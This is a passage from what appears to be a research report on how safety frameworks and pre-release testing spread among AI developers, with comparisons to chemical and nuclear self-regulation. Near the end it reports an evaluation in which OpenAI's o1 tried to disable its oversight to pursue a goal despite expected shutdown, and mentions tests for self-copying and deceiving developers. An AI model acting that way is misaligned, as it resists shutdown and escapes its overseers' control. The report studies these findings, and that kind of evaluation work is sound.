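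More data helps only if it captures the hidden trait. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an instant-messaging network that matched users on 46 characteristics to isolate the effect of friends on the adoption of an online service. The matching removed the influence of those characteristics, but any remaining similarity would still have counted as contagion. They also examine a test based on one-sided friendships. It relies on the idea that, if influence is at work, people should resemble those they name as friends more than those who name them. But Shalizi and Thomas produced the same asymmetry in a simulation with no influence.

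Researchers have proposed two ways to tell influence from a hidden trait that peers share. One is to measure the trait well enough to account for its effect either on adoption or on who is connected to whom. The other is to find a comparison case that is as similar to the adopter as its peer is, but that could not have influenced it. If the adopter follows its peer more closely than it follows the comparison case, the difference is presumably due to influence.

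*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that connected people also tend to share an environment, which can affect them all at once. It argues that collecting more information is unlikely to solve the similarity problem, because measuring every relevant trait across a large network is so expensive.

Both problems arise with AI developers. Some of their founders and senior researchers worked together before they became competitors, so two companies may publish similar policies because these people had the same worries. The companies also buy the same chips, hire from the same small pool of people and answer to the same governments.

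### Quality circles and hospital programmes

Quality circles are the standard example of a management fad. Their collapse is well documented, but it is harder to show that imitation among firms caused it. Part of Abrahamson's evidence that promoters lost interest along with the firms is the thickness of the proceedings of the International Association of Quality Circles, which grew and then shrank during the 1980s, much as the number of articles on quality circles did. These figures show that discussion of quality circles and their use rose and fell together, but not which led the other.

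Abrahamson and Fairchild found that consultants, journalists and other promoters began and stopped praising quality circles at different times, which helps to explain how the fad rose and fell. Events outside the market for management ideas also contributed, in a combination they regard as historically unique. They describe the result as "superstitious collective learning", because enthusiasm rather than reasoning had accompanied the rise. So even in this model case of a fad, copying between firms is only part of the explanation.

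A practice can also come back into fashion. Abrahamson counted articles about employee stock ownership published between 1914 and 1986 and found three separate swings in popularity. Someone who stopped counting at the low point of the first swing would have wrongly concluded that the fad was over.

*Customization or conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997), a study of total quality management in American hospitals, offers better evidence about motives because it examined what hospitals adopted as well as when. It combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 hospitals to measure how closely each hospital's programme matched the pattern that earlier adopters had set. Hospitals differ, so their programmes should also differ if each hospital was solving its own problems, but should converge on the standard version if hospitals were trying to look well run.

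Early adopters tailored the programme to their own needs and became more efficient, while late adopters conformed to the standard version and gained legitimacy. Westphal and colleagues also expected early adopters with many adopting partners to conform less, presumably because they could learn from those partners what to change, and late adopters with many such partners to conform more. The results supported this account. A tie between two organisations can therefore provide useful knowledge at first and create pressure to conform a few years later.

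This is some of the strongest evidence that motives shift as a practice spreads, but hospitals did not adopt early or late at random. The early adopters may have had better managers, who would have made almost any programme work. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also object to such a clean division between early and late adopters. They studied the same practice in American hospitals and found that economic and social considerations interact in the decisions of both groups.

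### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest of these cases to AI safety practices. Competing firms voluntarily promised to limit the harm their products and factories might do, at a time when the public was losing trust in them. There is also an independent record of the programme's results, which studies of management fads almost always lack.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Careful companies therefore had a reason to worry about careless ones. Jennifer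 Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. Similar codes in different industries may therefore reflect similar distrust. Copying also played a part. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that other sectors modelled programmes on Responsible Care and that the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it by 2000.

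Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

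King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether an industry programme could improve its members' behaviour without penalties. Shaming by fellow executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good methods might be enough. Alternatively, polluters might join to hide among cleaner companies (adverse selection), and members might then neglect the costly part of their promises because nobody could check (moral hazard).

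The American government had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, counting a pound of arsenic as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare firms that made different things on different scales, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were from that estimate.

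Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were those that did most of their business in chemicals. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also polluted more than comparable non-members and tended to work in more polluting branches of the industry. After the programme began, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did.

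That last result is less certain than it sounds. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between firms, membership no longer had a significant effect. This comparison relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster, rather than that it made them worse. The data covered only toxic emissions, not the codes' other aims, such as preventing accidents and preparing for emergencies.

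Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry's rate of improvement rose after 1990. The acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care, while members improved no faster than they had before. Without the comparison group, the programme would have appeared to work. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care might have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Lenox later gave a simpler explanation, telling Duke University's student newspaper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

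The programme changed after these findings. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's "mandatory compliance and auditing features", but acknowledged the argument that it began as a defence against regulation. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the improvement. If so, the industry responded to evidence, although it took more than ten years and the evidence came from outsiders. The stricter rules do not themselves show that emissions fell faster, and King and Lenox's figures end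 in 1996, so they cannot settle the matter.

Firms and countries kept adopting Responsible Care instead of dropping it, so it does not fit the definition of a fad. Yet it spread for a decade without a measurable effect on its members' pollution. A practice's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works, particularly if dropping it would attract more attention than keeping it and doing little.

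### What gave the nuclear industry's reviews their force

American nuclear power companies faced much the same problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, since another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect member companies' plants. Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

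Both programmes relied on peer pressure, but INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that oversees the plants and can shut them down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown. After that, a manager who received a bad report from INPO had reason to fear action by the commission as well as embarrassment.

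It also helped that the nuclear industry had far fewer companies than the chemical industry and that regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose business to one that did not. King and Lenox tentatively concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people with enough access to judge each firm and enough independence to report honestly. They suggested that certifiers, journalists and campaign groups might partly fill this role where no regulator does.

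The comparison covers only two industries, which differed in several ways at once, so it can't show how much each condition mattered. AI developers resemble the nuclear industry in number but the chemical industry in how fiercely they compete. They can therefore watch one another easily, but any developer that is more careful than the rest is at a disadvantage.

### Evidence that can work with a dozen firms

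Most of these methods need hundreds or thousands of cases. With twelve firms, statistics can still rule out coincidence. If twelve firms each adopted a practice in a randomly chosen month over two years, the chance that any month would have four or more adoptions is less than 3%. But the calculation doesn't show whether the firms copied each other or responded to a common shock.

Van den Bulte and Lilien's most useful comparison was between doctors who had many adopters among their contacts and doctors who had few. Researchers also can't make that comparison among frontier AI developers. The developers all know when one of them publishes a policy, so in any month they have nearly the same exposure to their peers.

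A researcher can study every member of a small group in detail, which is impossible in a large network. With twelve companies, for example, it is possible to read everything they have published on a subject. The most useful detail is often when work began. If a company was already drafting a policy before its rival published one, it cannot have got the idea from that publication, even if its own policy appeared a month later. If companies publish in the week before a deadline announced by a government, the deadline probably determined the timing, though they may still have copied the contents.

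The contents of companies' policies can also help show whether one copied another. Two companies facing the same danger might both decide to test for it without any contact, but they are much less likely to arrive separately at the same arbitrary cut-off, unusual phrase or omission. Shared quirks suggest copying, a common adviser or a legal template, and the dates and acknowledgements in the documents may show which. The hospital study suggests a further check. If late adopters' policies are closer to the standard version than early adopters' policies, even though the companies sell different products, legitimacy probably played a larger part in the later adoptions.

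To tell copying from a common shock, a researcher can look for a company that experienced only one of them. For example, a developer that a new law doesn't cover can still see what its rivals do. If it also adopts the practice the law requires, the law didn't force it to, although it may expect a similar law at home. If only the developers that the law covers adopt the practice, peer influence looks weak. Shalizi and Thomas describe the same comparison among friends. It works only if the covered and uncovered developers are otherwise similar.

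Social learning has the stricter requirement that results existed and adopters could have seen them. Companies that adopted a safety practice before anyone had published evidence that it worked cannot have been following public evidence of success. They might still have learned privately from staff who moved between employers, so ruling out social learning also requires checking interviews or internal records. If companies were learning from the results that did appear, bad results should have discouraged adoption as readily as good ones encouraged it.

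Whether a practice does any good is a separate question from why it spread. King and Lenox could investigate this for Responsible Care because they had measurements from before the programme began, government-required reports from every plant, and many comparable firms that had not joined. Researchers studying frontier AI will seldom have such a group of non-adopters, because most leading developers have adopted at least some version of each practice. They may learn more by comparing how thoroughly developers carry out the same promise, provided that someone other than the developer measures this.

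## How did safety frameworks spread among AI developers?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by March 2025 twelve developers had one. The total rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, much as the Bass model predicts. The exact dates fit the model less well, because more than half of the frameworks came out within weeks of a deadline that most of the companies had accepted nine months earlier.

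### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

| Date | Publication | Developers with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 3 |
| Mid-2024 | Naver's AI Safety Framework and Magic's AGI Readiness Policy | 5 |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon, and a draft from xAI | 11 |
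| By March 2025 | NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 12 |
| April 2025 | Second version of OpenAI's framework | 12 |
| August 2025 | xAI's full framework, replacing the draft | 12 |
| December 2025 | No new developers in METR's updated comparison | 12 |
| February 2026 | Third version of Anthropic's policy | At least 12 |
| April 2026 | New versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | At least 12 |

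Since March 2025, developers have mostly revised existing frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety using evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists new versions from several of the twelve. It still lists no framework from France's Mistral or China's Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), although both had promised one.

### The Seoul pledge

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI that began in Britain in 2023. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

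The text is fairly specific about what a framework should contain. Companies must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and give examples. They must explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy the model. They must also assign staff and resources to the work and explain how outsiders are involved. But the text sets no penalty for a company that publishes a thin framework, publishes late or doesn't publish one.

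*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Three days earlier, NVIDIA, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the pledge, bringing the number of signatories to twenty (MLex, 2025). Magic had already published its framework, and NVIDIA published its own within weeks.

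Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from the list of published frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, all of China
- Mistral, of France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, of the United Arab Emirates
- Inflection AI, of the United States
- IBM, which summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks
- Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices

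Even the companies that published a framework did not necessarily keep the whole promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that tracked the pledge, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had fallen short on at least one component, including Mistral, Meta and xAI.

### How far the deadline explains the timing

The adoption hazard shows how abruptly adoption started and stopped. Five of the twenty signatories had published a framework before February 2025, which left fifteen without one. Seven of those fifteen published in February or March, so the hazard for those two months was

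7 / 15 = 0.47, or 47%

In the Bass model the hazard is p + qF, where F is the share of companies that have adopted. F had just risen from 25% (5 of 20) to 60% (12 of 20), so the hazard should have risen too. If companies ignored each other completely, q would be zero and the hazard would have stayed at 47%. Even then, about four of the remaining eight companies should have published in the next two months, and the chance that none would was about 0.7%. None did, and METR's count was still twelve in December.

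The calculation treats all twenty companies as signatories from the start, although four joined only days before the deadline. Leaving those four out hardly changes the result. Four of the sixteen original signatories had published frameworks before February 2025, and six of the other twelve published theirs around the deadline, which gives a hazard of 50%. If xAI's draft doesn't count as a framework, the hazard for all twenty companies is 40%.

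The Bass model could still fit the spread of frameworks. Its population is the companies that will eventually adopt, and a list of signatories may be a poor guide to which companies those are. If only about a dozen were ever likely to publish a framework, adoption stopped because all of them had done so. With a population of twelve, a start in September 2023, and p = 0.08 and q = 3.4 per year, the Bass formula gives 5.0 adopters after one year and 11.5 after two, compared with actual counts of 5 and 12.

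That is a close fit, but a model with two free parameters and a population chosen afterwards can fit almost any pair of yearly totals. The months in between are a better test. The same curve predicts that nine companies would have published by the end of January 2025, but only five had. F had stayed at five-twelfths since the previous summer, so on the Bass model the hazard should have been the same in the autumn as in early February. Yet no company published in the autumn, and seven did in February and March. Luck might explain part of this in such a small group, but the deadline explains it far more easily.

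The reply also needs a reason to think the remaining eight companies were never likely adopters, other than their failure to publish. There is one for IBM, Samsung and Inflection, which were not then competing to build the most capable general-purpose models. Removing them leaves seventeen companies and makes the hazard around the deadline 7/12, or 58%. At that rate, the chance that none of the remaining five would publish in the next two months is still only about 1%.

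It is hard to argue on technical grounds that Mistral was an unlikely adopter. In October 2026 it released a preview of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and described it as state of the art among open models for cybersecurity work. But Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed the American debate over AI safety as a cover for rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down. A company led by someone with that view may well have been an unlikely adopter, even though it signed the pledge. If attitudes decide who adopts, however, the Bass model leaves out the most important variable.

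Mistral may also have a framework that the public cannot see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A private document would not count as adoption, but it could affect how the company works.

The deadline therefore explains most of the timing of the later frameworks, but not why the companies signed the pledge. Sixteen of them agreed to be named on the same day, and none would have wanted to be the one leading developer missing from the list. Peer pressure could have had most of its effect in the spring of 2024, during private talks with the two governments, and we would still see the same publication dates.

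Companies that had not signed the pledge offer a partial check on its influence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before the pledge existed, and Magic published one before joining. Magic is the most interesting case because it was a small start-up with no promise to keep, so it must have had some other reason to publish, whether its rivals' example, outside advice or its own worries. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and had no public framework by June 2026, although they could see what their American rivals had published as easily as Magic could.

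But nationality confounds that comparison. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories did, so signing the pledge seems to have made little difference to Chinese companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, they have signed a Chinese set of safety commitments instead. Z.ai had said that it was working on a plan for existential risks, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but six months later it still had no framework.

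Two explanations fit the American pattern equally well. Companies may have mainly copied those they compete with for staff, customers and attention, or they may have been responding to the same domestic politics.

### Did the others follow Anthropic?

The three frameworks that came before the pledge are the best place to look for imitation. Anthropic's came first. When it introduced the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version.

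Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and expected that policies like its own might become industry standards and later inform laws. This makes its claim of influence more plausible, because it was presumably promoting the idea as well as setting an example. It also gives Anthropic a reason to see its own influence in what other developers did next. In the same post, Anthropic replaced several of the policy's firm commitments, including its promise to pause, with weaker ones, which gave it some further reason to report successes.

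The order of publication fits the claim that other developers followed Anthropic within "a few months", but the timing fits less well for Google DeepMind. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic. Google DeepMind took eight months, which is longer than "a few" usually means, and published in the same month as the Seoul summit. If it knew that governments were about to ask for such a document, it had a good reason to publish one first, regardless of what Anthropic had done.

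METR's advice could instead explain all three. METR introduced the concept in 2023, before Anthropic's policy came out, and has since written example frameworks and offered to help companies write their own. If METR was recommending the same idea to several developers at once, Anthropic may simply have been the quickest to act on it. METR's role would then be similar to Lederle's in the tetracycline case.

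Government pressure also began before Anthropic's policy. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and to report publicly on safety. A company that had promised this would soon need internal rules for deciding what to do with the test results. But the commitments did not call for capability thresholds, so they better explain why the companies wrote frameworks at all than why the frameworks were so similar.

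The effect of shared staff is harder to assess. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers at all three companies had read and discussed the same arguments about dangerous AI for years. The order of publication doesn't show whether the companies influenced one another or wrote similar frameworks because of this shared background. Records of when each company began drafting would help.

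The early frameworks share a structure, in which a dangerous ability triggers a stronger safeguard, but they use different terms. Anthropic sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have copied Anthropic's idea without its wording, but the frameworks would also look like this if all three companies had heard the idea from METR.

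Some later frameworks look more like direct borrowing, though not from Anthropic. In extracts METR collected in March 2025, Amazon's framework uses the term "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is close to Google DeepMind's term. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor at the time, grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did. These resemblances are at most weak evidence of borrowing. Security engineers have long graded software flaws on the same four-step scale, so Microsoft could have taken it from them.

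Anthropic's claim is therefore probably true in a weak sense. Its policy showed that a leading developer could publish such a document and stay in business, and it gave employees at other companies an example to cite. The evidence does not show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have had no framework without Anthropic's policy.

The other eleven developers did not adopt frameworks because of public evidence that frameworks worked. Anthropic's best evidence that its policy changed its own behaviour is that the policy led it to develop better filters for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content. It first put the corresponding set of stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025, two months after the twelfth framework appeared. The other developers had all committed themselves before they could see Anthropic's policy trigger a higher level of protection, or whether that protection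 helped. Social learning in the strict sense is therefore a poor explanation, although companies may have learned something in private.

Later results were mixed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Every framework built on thresholds has this problem, and eleven other companies had adopted the general approach before anyone reported it.

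### What the companies copied

METR's comparisons show how closely the later frameworks follow the early ones. METR drew up its list of common elements in August 2024 by comparing the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list now has nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection against theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and conditions for halting deployment. Because the list came from those three policies, the number of elements in another company's framework roughly measures how closely it resembles them. The table shows how many elements METR found in each framework in March and December 2025.

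| Developer | First framework | Elements, March 2025 | Elements, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | September 2023 to May 2024 | 9 each | 9 each |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | 7 | 7 |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | 5 | 5 |
| G42, Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 each | 9 each |
| Meta | February 2025 | 8 | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 | 5 | 6 |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | 3 | 5 |
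| Cohere | February 2025 | 3 | 4 |

Among the American hospitals, late adopters had conformed to the standard version more than early adopters, but AI developers do not clearly follow that pattern. Magic and Naver averaged 6 elements in March 2025, and the seven companies that published around the deadline averaged 6.4. Four of those seven had written something very close to the standard version, while Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI had left out much of it. By December, those three and Meta had moved somewhat closer to the standard. They may have felt some pressure to conform after publication, though new laws could have had the same effect.

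The omissions matter more because the companies had pledged in Seoul to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. In March 2025 only six of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contained all three corresponding elements: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The same six were the only ones in December. So ten months after the deadline, only six of the twenty signatories had met some of the pledge's most important terms on paper. METR's categories do not match the pledge word for word, and a stricter reader could reach a lower figure, since The Midas Project counted Meta among the companies that fell short.

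The presence of an element is weak evidence of its strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework can therefore contain every element on METR's list and still score no more than about a third of the marks.

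Low marks were to be expected, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods and some of what the criteria require may not yet be possible for AI. The standard comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Like METR's counts, the scores cover what companies wrote down and not what they do.

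Comparing the companies with one another avoids most of these objections. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score among the twelve companies. A company that copied the top-scoring commitments on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would need no new science or ideas, because at least one competitor had already published each commitment. If developers had been reading each other's frameworks to find the best safeguards, the gap should have been smaller.

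The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and who can object. The companies' best efforts combined scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Governance should be among the easiest parts to copy, since other industries have long used risk officers and internal auditors. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in any detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk. METR, by contrast, found provisions on accountability in all twelve frameworks by December 2025. Almost every company seems to have copied the section on accountability without the parts that would let someone overrule its managers.

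Vague wording had a similar effect. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. A framework that leads engineers to run a test they would otherwise have skipped does some good even if nobody outside the company can verify it.

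Companies had little reason to go further if they mainly wanted credit for having a framework. In May 2024, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not, but paid almost no attention to what the early policies contained or whether companies followed them. This is one person's impression, but it describes conditions in which companies can easily imitate each other for the sake of legitimacy, because everyone can see who has a framework and hardly anyone checks what is in it.

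*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' conduct with the older White House commitments. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders, and looks for evidence in what each of the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. A company that kept its commitments but published no evidence of it would score badly, so the figures are best read as a measure of demonstrated compliance.

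Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The low scores are partly excusable, because a company may not want to describe its defences to potential thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own. But Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA also scored zero, and METR found that each had a framework with provisions on weight security by March 2025. In a few weeks around the Seoul deadline, these companies went from no public evidence on weight security to a written policy. The policies made the companies more transparent, though they don't show that security had changed.

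The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six published safety frameworks, and the forum has issued its own guide to what a framework should contain. Regular contact between the companies could have spread good practice, as ties between hospitals seem to have done among early adopters of total quality management. But the six are also among the richest developers, have the most public attention to lose, and were six of the seven companies that signed the first round of White House commitments. The seventh, Inflection, was outside the forum and scored lower, but one small company is too little evidence to separate the effect of membership from the effects of size and early commitment.

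## How did testing before release spread, and who lets outsiders in?

Developers tested for dangerous abilities before they had frameworks for acting on the results. OpenAI published such tests in March 2023, six months before the first safety framework, and its main American rivals followed. The practice then spread slowly, and by mid-2026 several well-known developers in other countries still published almost nothing. Access for outside testers was even more limited, although two companies widened it considerably in autumn 2026.

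### The first tests and system cards

The system card grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. In March 2023 it published one for GPT-4 that also covered catastrophic misuse. Specialists had tried to get the model's help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks, and the Alignment Research Center had tested whether it could gather money and copy itself without human help.

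OpenAI published its card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic described its own tests for biological risk that July, and its card for Claude 3 in March 2024 also covered cyberattacks and autonomy. Google DeepMind published detailed results for its Gemini models the same month, and Meta's card for Llama 3 followed in April. These four companies all reported tests for severe risks within 13 months. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, 29 months after OpenAI's card for GPT-4.

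The Alignment Research Center had already tested Anthropic's Claude by the time OpenAI published the GPT-4 card, so Anthropic can't have got the idea of testing from that card, even though its own report came later. The two companies had the same adviser, and Anthropic's report came out in July, the month when both promised the White House that they would test for such dangers. Imitation better explains the format. Once OpenAI had published a long system card with its best model, a rival that released a model without one could expect questions.

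The companies also chose to test for much the same dangers. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that the companies define dangerous abilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to cover. Companies that had borrowed their list of risks would behave this way. But METR and several governments were recommending similar lists, so the similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom.

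### Nine developers' grades

The institute's summer 2026 index is the broadest comparison of what developers now do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades. Testing falls under risk assessment, an area whose six indicators are tests for dangerous abilities, methods for drawing those abilities out, controlled trials with people, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for reporting flaws.

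| Developer | Risk assessment | Answered the survey | Frontier Model Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | D- | No | No |
| Z.ai | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | No | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | No | No |

Reviewers credited OpenAI with covering the widest range of risks and Anthropic with strong tests of whether models can do AI research or deceive their developers. Google DeepMind gave less detail in its model cards. Meta had expanded its testing but left out manipulation. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research. The four companies that received an F offered almost nothing to assess.

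Like the scores for the White House commitments, these grades measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. The institute cannot check what companies tell it, so it has to assume official reports are true.

Even the best grades were only C+, partly because nearly all the companies shared the same gaps. None had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do something dangerous. Anthropic had run such trials on earlier models. The lack of a current one does not necessarily mean the practice is in decline, because a long trial can end after its model has been replaced, as one of Anthropic's biology trials did. Almost no company had an independent expert review its evaluations either. That gap is harder to excuse, because auditing is an old practice.

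### Why has testing hardly reached Mistral or DeepSeek?

The four members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index took the top four places for risk assessment. If membership were unrelated to the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. One explanation is that companies copy only a small circle of peers. In the Bass model, q would then be high inside the circle and close to zero outside it. Adoption would rise quickly among members and then stall, even though everyone else could read the members' system cards.

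Some companies may lack a reason to care how their safety practices compare with others'. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" by making those practices easy to compare. Such pressure works best on a company whose customers, staff or regulators read the comparison. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the institute's survey.

xAI is the most useful case for this explanation. It is American, well funded and competes directly with the leaders, but it is not a forum member and scored below all four companies that are. Nationality and money therefore can't account for the whole pattern. Meta's history, on the other hand, counts against giving the forum itself much credit. Meta reported tests for weapons and cyberattacks in April 2024 and joined in May, so whatever led it to test was already at work. The forum may simply attract companies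 that are inclined to test.

DeepSeek and Mistral may also have their own reasons. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, and a weaker model may be less dangerous. That excuse is less convincing for Mistral, given the cybersecurity abilities it claimed for its October 2026 preview. In any case, a developer has to test its model somehow to know that it is too weak to be dangerous.

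Both companies also publish the weights of major models. After publishing weights, a developer cannot withdraw the model or add safeguards to everyone's copy, so a bad test result could threaten the whole release. This makes testing less attractive but doesn't prevent it. Meta tested Llama 3, whose weights it published, and OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models and had METR review the method.

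Some testing may also go unpublished. Chinese developers answer to regulators who can demand information privately, so the institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese rules. The reviewers still gave all three Chinese companies an F. Imitation within a circle would explain the grades well, but so would a simpler account in which companies whose leaders worry about catastrophe test for it, publish the results and join the same groups. Mistral's chief executive has made clear that he does not share that worry. If a sceptical company joined the circle and then started testing, that would support imitation, while a worried company that kept testing alone outside the circle would support the simpler account.

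### Outside testers before 2026

METR objected when people called its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit, because it had worked under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. Governments soon set up their own testers. The UK's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI reached agreements with its American counterpart that August, and by the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

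Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, also tested o1. In one test, the model was given a goal, along with reason to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing it and that nobody was watching. It tried to switch off its oversight 5% of the time. OpenAI published the result in the model's system card. OpenAI has since said that outside assessors give it some protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one expects.

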